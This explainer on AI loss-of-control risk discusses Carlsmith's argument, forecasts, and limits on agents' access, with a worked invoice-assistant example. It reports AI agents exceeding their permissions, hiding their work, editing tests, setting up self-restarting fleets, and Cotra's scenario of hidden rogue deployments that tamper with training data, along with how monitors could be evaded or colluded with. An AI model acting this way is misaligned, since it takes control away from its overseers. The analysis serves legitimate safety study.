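Extinction is the hardest outcome to establish. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some would probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone proposing an extinction scenario has to explain how the harm spread, why nobody managed to stop it, and why no group survived or recovered. According to the paper, each step must have its own argument. Evidence that an AI system could crash financial markets or start a regional war doesn't show that it could kill everyone.

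Carlsmith's fifth premise requires only disempowerment, but he still has to explain why it would be permanent. The October paper describes a slow route, in which people hand over important decisions until they can no longer take them back. People who hand over decisions still have control as long as they can replace the systems and reverse the arrangement.

The paper expresses the general problem as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is AI systems' ability to do things with serious consequences and C_control is people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The gap widens if C_AI grows faster than C_control. That alone doesn't mean disaster, because the safeguards may have had plenty of margin, and a gap that stays the same may already be dangerous. Nobody has an agreed way to measure either quantity, so the equation is only shorthand for asking whether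 safeguards are keeping up.

According to the same paper, harmful use by people, badly run organisations and competition between companies could each cause a catastrophe, even without an AI agent that has aims of its own. A person could make the plans and rely on an AI system for the skill to carry them out. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no strategy because its makers did the planning. A government with far more capable tools might use them to take power and ensure that nobody could ever remove it.

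Carlsmith deliberately leaves such cases out, so his 5% estimate doesn't cover every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Refusing to build APS systems wouldn't remove the danger from misuse. But people who direct AI systems have to communicate, move money and give orders, and police and intelligence agencies know how to look for these activities. The people directing the systems also have limited attention, whereas agents that plan for themselves can keep going without instructions.

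### How close did the Hugging Face attack come?

Cotra's answer to this is one of the most quoted remarks about the incident. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the remark with the qualification that a takeover would happen by first taking over the AI company. *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover* quotes a shorter version without that qualification, which sounds more immediate.

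This is a judgement about distance, not a 50% chance of a takeover. Cotra is comparing the July agents with earlier ones that worked alone and edited a test or looked up the answers. The July agents were far more numerous, worked together on much longer projects and put more effort into hiding what they had done. She thinks one more jump of this size could give agents a strong motive to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside the company without anyone's knowledge. In August, she estimated that agents would probably be capable of this within six months unless security improved dramatically, and that they might already be capable of it.

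In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, she describes what could follow. The hidden agents would no longer be limited by the time and computing budget of an assigned task. They could recruit new models as the company trained them, or tamper with the new models' training data. Meanwhile, the company would be handing more and more of its research to AI systems, and the hidden group could gradually gain control of that work. By then, governments and armed forces might also depend on the company's systems.

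Cotra also gives the best reason to doubt that the July agents were close to this, which is that they hardly thought about people. Agents that gained control of part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July acted so conspicuously that the company soon shut them down. She suspects that this carelessness came from the situation they were in, because the same models understand people well when they act as chatbots. If they had expected humans to check their work, and not just an automated system, she thinks they might have tried just as hard to fool the humans. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

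In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, instead blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering that would have prevented the incident. She says talk of autonomous machines suits the company because it shifts the blame and makes the product look powerful. She isn't replying to Cotra's estimate, and the two views conflict less than they seem to. Good engineering might well have stopped these agents, but Cotra's scenario starts inside an AI company, so it depends on whether such companies will do the engineering that OpenAI neglected here.

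Other critics object to describing AI agents in human terms. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticises the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, for writing that the agents felt frustration, formed a conspiracy and died. This is a fair criticism of Patel's account, but Cotra's estimate doesn't depend on the agents having felt anything.

Contraptions' *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, an essay written with AI assistance, warns that people can interpret almost anything the agents did as support for their own theory. It calls for experiments in which competing explanations predict different results.

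"More than 50%" looks too high when measured against Carlsmith's premises. The attack is good evidence that developers can build useful agents that seek power in ways nobody intended, which bears on the third premise. But it did far less than $1 trillion of damage. The agents made themselves hard to remove. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel cites Hugging Face's report that they had built a fleet across 11 machines that kept restarting itself, and says that the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. Even so, the agents lost their access within a week, before reaching the hardest part of a takeover.

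### What forecasters say

80,000 Hours collects several estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. They are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and time periods.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | From 0.00002% to more than 77% |
| AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% on average |
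| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers in a 2023 survey | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction | Not stated | 5% (median) |
| AI risk and policy specialists in a 2026 MIT FutureTech study | Catastrophic harm from AI capabilities | Within five years | Roughly 10 to 20% |

The 2026 figure is higher than all the others except the top of the reviewers' range, even though it covers only five years. But that study's threshold for "catastrophic" is far below human extinction, and its specialists were considering a wider range of dangers than power-seeking AI, so the figure doesn't mean that experts have become several times more worried about extinction.

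Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In the tournament, they gave extinction from AI about one-eighth the probability that the AI experts did. Superforecasters may be better at resisting a dramatic story, while the experts know more about the technology. But people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to become experts on it. The superforecasters' track record comes from questions that were settled within a few years, so it is weaker evidence of who is right about 2100. The tournament also took place before companies had built anything like the agents of 2026.

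## What limiting access can and cannot do

If access to the outside world makes an AI agent more likely to seek power, limiting that access may reduce the risk. Whether it does depends on which access people remove and what the agent can still achieve honestly without it.

Carlsmith's 2021 report describes two ways to control an agent's circumstances. Controlling its options means changing what it could do if it tried, for example by running it on a computer without an internet connection. Controlling its incentives means leaving an option open but making it a bad choice given the agent's goals. For example, an AI system might be able to impersonate a human but refrain because it predicts that people would catch it. In Carlsmith's example of the contractor Bob, withholding the bank details limits Bob's options, and the law shapes his incentives.

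In the rule for when seeking power is worthwhile, removing an option mainly lowers p, the chance of success, or A, the value of the prize, but it can also lower S, the value of behaving well. In the earlier invented example, p = 0.5, A = 100, I = 20, F = 50 and S = 20. The left side is 15, which is less than S, so the agent behaves. If the company closes a payment account that nobody was checking, p might drop to 0.05 and the left side to −43.5. If it instead takes away an archive that the agent needs for its research, S might drop to 10 while p stays at 0.5. The left side is then greater than S, so seeking power is worthwhile even though the agent has less access.

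A restriction can backfire if it blocks legitimate work but still lets the AI gain power. The trouble at OpenAI began in a similar way, when an agent had to use online files it could not open.

Limits on access also make testing more informative. Carlsmith notes that it is easier to ensure good behaviour when a system works in conditions similar to those in which people have already seen it behave well. For example, a company can test an agent that only processes invoices on most kinds of invoice it will see, but it cannot test an agent with open internet access on most of what is online.

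### What the *Playbook* would restrict

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) focus on limits of this kind. They would ideally base safeguards on what a system is able and inclined to do, but researchers don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, how those abilities combine, or how much of each would be dangerous. An organisation can much more easily list the tools and accounts it has given a system, so the *Playbook* concentrates on deployment context, affordances and permissions.

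A system's deployment context is where it works and what job it does there. A system that transcribes old documents for an army poses much less risk than one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm and could spread before anyone had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

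For each affordance, the organisation asks whether the job requires it, then lists everything the system could do with it, including anything harmful. It then sets permissions that limit the affordance to what the job needs. It repeats the review whenever the risk changes, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one.

Stix and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that manages a user's email. They remove its internet access because the user can supply the information it needs. They also remove its permission to delete messages, since archiving clears the inbox just as well and the user can retrieve archived messages. The assistant can still see the user's calendar, but only which times are free. It can attach files only from a folder that the user fills.

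Limits on access work whatever the reason for an AI's bad behaviour. An assistant that cannot delete emails won't delete them by mistake, on a stranger's instructions or to hide something. This is a big advantage while researchers still argue over why agents misbehave.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also recommends separating working out what to do from doing it. A very capable system can recommend an action without having the authority to carry it out, and the paper says that better performance shouldn't automatically bring more authority. It adds that narrow permissions don't prove that a system is safe, and that wide ones can be reasonable where other controls work.

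### An assistant that handles invoices

Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to read suppliers' invoices, match them to orders, prepare payments and answer routine questions. The table applies the *Playbook*'s questions to the assistant's access, instead of taking the easiest course and giving it the same access as the accounts clerk who did this work before.

| Access | Does the job need it? | Possible limit | What the limit costs |
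|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Yes | The invoices inbox only | Staff must forward invoices sent elsewhere |
| Orders and supplier records | Yes | Reading only | A person must enter changes, including new bank details |
| Payments | Partly | The assistant prepares them and a person releases them | Staff time, and some late payments |
| Outgoing email | Partly | Suppliers already on file only | New suppliers wait longer for answers |
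| The open internet | No | None at all | A person must look up unfamiliar companies |
| Running its own code | No | A fixed tool for matching and adding up | The assistant can't read some unusual files |
| Deleting records | No | Archiving only | A little storage space |
| Creating accounts or changing permissions | No | None at all | Almost nothing |

Some limits on access disrupt a company's work much more than others, and a limit that adds more safety isn't always more disruptive. For example, if an AI assistant that pays suppliers can't change their bank details, it can send money only to accounts that a person has already approved. Suppliers rarely change banks, so this limit disrupts the company's work very little.

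Requiring a person to release every payment takes much more staff time. If the company gets 200 invoices a day and each takes two minutes to check, the checking takes nearly seven hours a day, so automating the job has saved the company little. Approval fatigue would also make the checking less reliable.

The company could instead let the assistant pay small invoices that match an order, and send the rest to a person. If that person receives 20 invoices a day, checking them takes 40 minutes. The company should also limit the daily total of automatic payments, because an agent can get around a limit on each payment by splitting a large one, as a model did in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank. With a daily limit of $20,000, that is the most the company can lose through automatic payments before somebody looks at the accounts the next morning.

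These limits do not prevent the assistant from influencing the people it works with. It can describe an invoice as urgent, or leave out a reason to doubt it, and a busy person may approve the payment.

### Systems that only answer questions

Long before anyone had built agents like those of 2026, philosophers and AI researchers asked whether people could safely use a machine far more intelligent than themselves by sealing it off from the world.

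In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered what would happen if machines began designing ever more intelligent machines. One precaution he discussed was to develop such systems slowly, inside a simulated world that receives no information from the real one. The systems would find it hard to manipulate the people watching them, because they would learn nothing about those people.

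Limiting a system's access to the outside world is difficult because even watching the system lets it affect the watcher. Sealing it off completely would also block the scientific discoveries and good advice it was built to provide. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence would almost certainly escape from a virtual world if it wanted to.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied a less extreme proposal, an "oracle" that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, the paper covers the machine's physical security, the possibility that the oracle will manipulate its users, and which questions are safe to ask.

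Physical security does not stop an AI from manipulating people. If people act on an oracle's answers, it already has access to the world through them. A government that follows an oracle's economic advice has given it influence over the economy, even if the machine is in a locked room with no network connection. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne similarly argued in 2022 that a learning agent that can only put text on a screen might still mislead the reader into giving it more access.

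One way to limit an oracle's influence is to allow it only very short answers. A yes-or-no answer can distinguish between only two possibilities, which gives the oracle little ability to influence anyone. But 20 such answers can distinguish between more than a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), so a long consultation could still convey a detailed plan. Short answers slow the oracle's influence, and they also make the oracle much less useful.

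In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. This would catch a mistake that only one of them made. It would help less if they had all learned similar aims, because they might give the same misleading answer. Bostrom recommended such restrictions only as a supplement to giving a system good motives.

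A sealed system still has some power, but having to work through people puts it at a disadvantage. People can take their time, ask a colleague or refuse. They can also check some answers without trusting the system. A computer program can verify each step of a mathematical proof, however persuasive or devious the system that wrote it. Nobody can check advice about which scientist to hire in the same way. A sealed system is therefore much safer for some questions than for others, and companies will want answers to both kinds.

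In 1993, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a reason to doubt that human caution would be enough. He imagined being locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly than he does. Given years of his own time, he thought he could come up with helpful advice that would also happen to set him free. This is a convincing worry about a machine with that kind of advantage and a goal of escaping, but it has little bearing on an invoice assistant.

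### The case that power can be limited

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more optimistic about restrictions. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that debates about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. The usual worry is that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and that this will lead to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to think that nothing can stop a capable enough system from gaining power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power.

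They don't propose that a person should approve everything. They think that would remove most of the benefit of automation, so the person would become a rubber stamp or the company would lose out to a less careful rival. They prefer methods that engineers already use on other systems:

- giving each program the least access it needs
- circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold
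- audits, and monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong
- making actions reversible where possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations hand over power gradually, trusting a system with important jobs only after it has done well in unimportant ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get as far as running a factory.

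An obvious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a system might behave well in order to be trusted. They regard this as an important engineering problem and think defenders have advantages, such as being able to look inside the system. That hope is reasonable, but it makes their argument depend on researchers getting better at detecting deception.

The attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence for both sides. It happened during testing, before anyone had given the agents an important job, which is when Narayanan and Kapoor would expect problems to appear. Better engineering of the ordinary kind they recommend might well have prevented it. But the failure spread beyond the test, and the agents had used very little access to gain a great deal more.

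Their view also relies on a prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that typical experiments test whether people will change an opinion or give up a small bonus, so the results are weak evidence about whether a machine could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

Even if the forecast is right, it may not help much. An employee who gives an agent another password usually thinks it is in their own interest, because the agent will finish the job sooner. Claude Code's users approve almost all of its requests without being tricked. An agent seeking more access might need only a plausible work-related reason.

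### What companies and regulators have done

Regulators have so far told companies to manage the risk and left them to decide which access to restrict. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers of the most advanced models should assess and reduce. The code defines loss of control as the risk that humans will lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

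Read literally, that could cover an agent that makes one unauthorised purchase. Stix and colleagues think the Code was aimed at much bigger failures, because it also says a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the European market. If they are right, this part of the Code doesn't cover most everyday cases in which agents exceed their permissions.

California's Senate Bill 53, from 2025, includes loss of control among the safety incidents that large developers must identify and report. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up two AI safety laws, which might lead to a "kill switch" for AI systems. Such a switch would be a last resort if limits on access failed, and it would be hard to build because modern AI systems often run on many computers at once.

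AI companies restricted their own tests after the incidents of 2026. OpenAI rebuilt the package store that its agents had taken over, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. That should prevent a repeat of the cases in which Claude acted on real websites, but it also means Anthropic learns less about how Claude behaves online. Anthropic can test Claude on imitation websites instead, but a model may recognize that they are fake, and models sometimes behave better when they suspect a test.

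In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that companies moved quickly to lock down their systems, but their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. The events of the summer support this. OpenAI learned that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face only after the attack was public, and Anthropic didn't realise that some of its tests were online. A company that relies on a restriction also needs a way to detect when the restriction has failed.

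The new restrictions also apply mostly to testing, where they take nothing away from customers. Stein's download figures and Claude Code's auto mode suggest that agents have been getting more access outside testing.

### Whether the limits will last

Stix and colleagues expect their recommendations to become less effective over time. Restrictions make a system less useful, so the better AI gets, the more a company or country gives up by keeping the restrictions. More advanced systems might also persuade people to lift the limits, or find ways around them. The *Playbook* predicts that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if anything went wrong.

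Something could go wrong even if the system's aims were exactly as intended. Stix and colleagues give the example of early GPT models, which responded to one very rare string of characters by explaining the word "distribute". Nobody had predicted this fault. Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove in advance that a system has no such faults, so they compare every deployment in a state of vulnerability to a roll of the dice.

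The comparison is right that small risks add up when repeated. If each of 1,000 deployments has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. But disaster is nearly certain in the long run only if the risk stays high enough. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total over all future years is less than 2%. The *Playbook*'s pessimism therefore depends on safety methods improving too slowly to keep the total risk low, which may be true but needs its own argument.

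In a later essay on controlling AI systems' options, Carlsmith identifies a more basic limit. A sufficiently advanced system could use strategies that people wouldn't have thought to block and might not recognise even while watching. Weaker systems pose more practical problems, since checking every action is expensive and a check may come too late.

Limits on access can make monitoring much more effective by forcing a harmful plan to take more steps. Suppose a company checks a random 10% of an agent's actions and would recognise any harmful one. If the agent needs five harmful actions to succeed, there is a 59% chance that the company checks none of them (0.9⁵). If it needs 50, the chance is about 0.5%. The daily limit on the invoice assistant adds steps in this way, because stealing a large sum would take weeks. Holding each payment for a day before it goes out would also give the company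 time to stop a theft that it doesn't catch immediately.

AI systems could do much of the checking, since they are faster and cheaper than people. Carlsmith distinguishes checkers that people can trust not to work against them, such as weak older models, from checkers that might cooperate with the system they check, such as another copy of it. A company can test the second kind by planting bad actions to see whether it reports them. He thinks this may work for moderately capable systems but would be very risky with a superintelligence, which might find ways to coordinate with its checker that no human would notice.

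He concludes that controlling options is most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent. People could use such systems, under restrictions, to help work out how to give later ones safe motives. He thinks that by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, developers will probably also need to be able to rely on its motives.

That plan needs companies to keep the restrictions in place even if their rivals drop them. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can handle this, as it has in other industries. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was careful and now leads the market, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. But a car crash has an obvious victim and culprit. They admit that regulators have done much worse with social media, where it is hard to show what caused the harm. An agent that quietly collects passwords is more like social media,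 because regulators may see no harm for a long time. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, where the pressure to drop restrictions may be strongest.

Competition will probably lead companies to drop some limits sooner than others. A company gains almost nothing by letting its invoice assistant delete records or change suppliers' bank details, so those restrictions could last a long time even in a very competitive market. Internet access is harder to refuse, because a rival's assistant that can look up new suppliers will get more done. Having a person approve every payment costs the most, so companies would probably drop that limit first.
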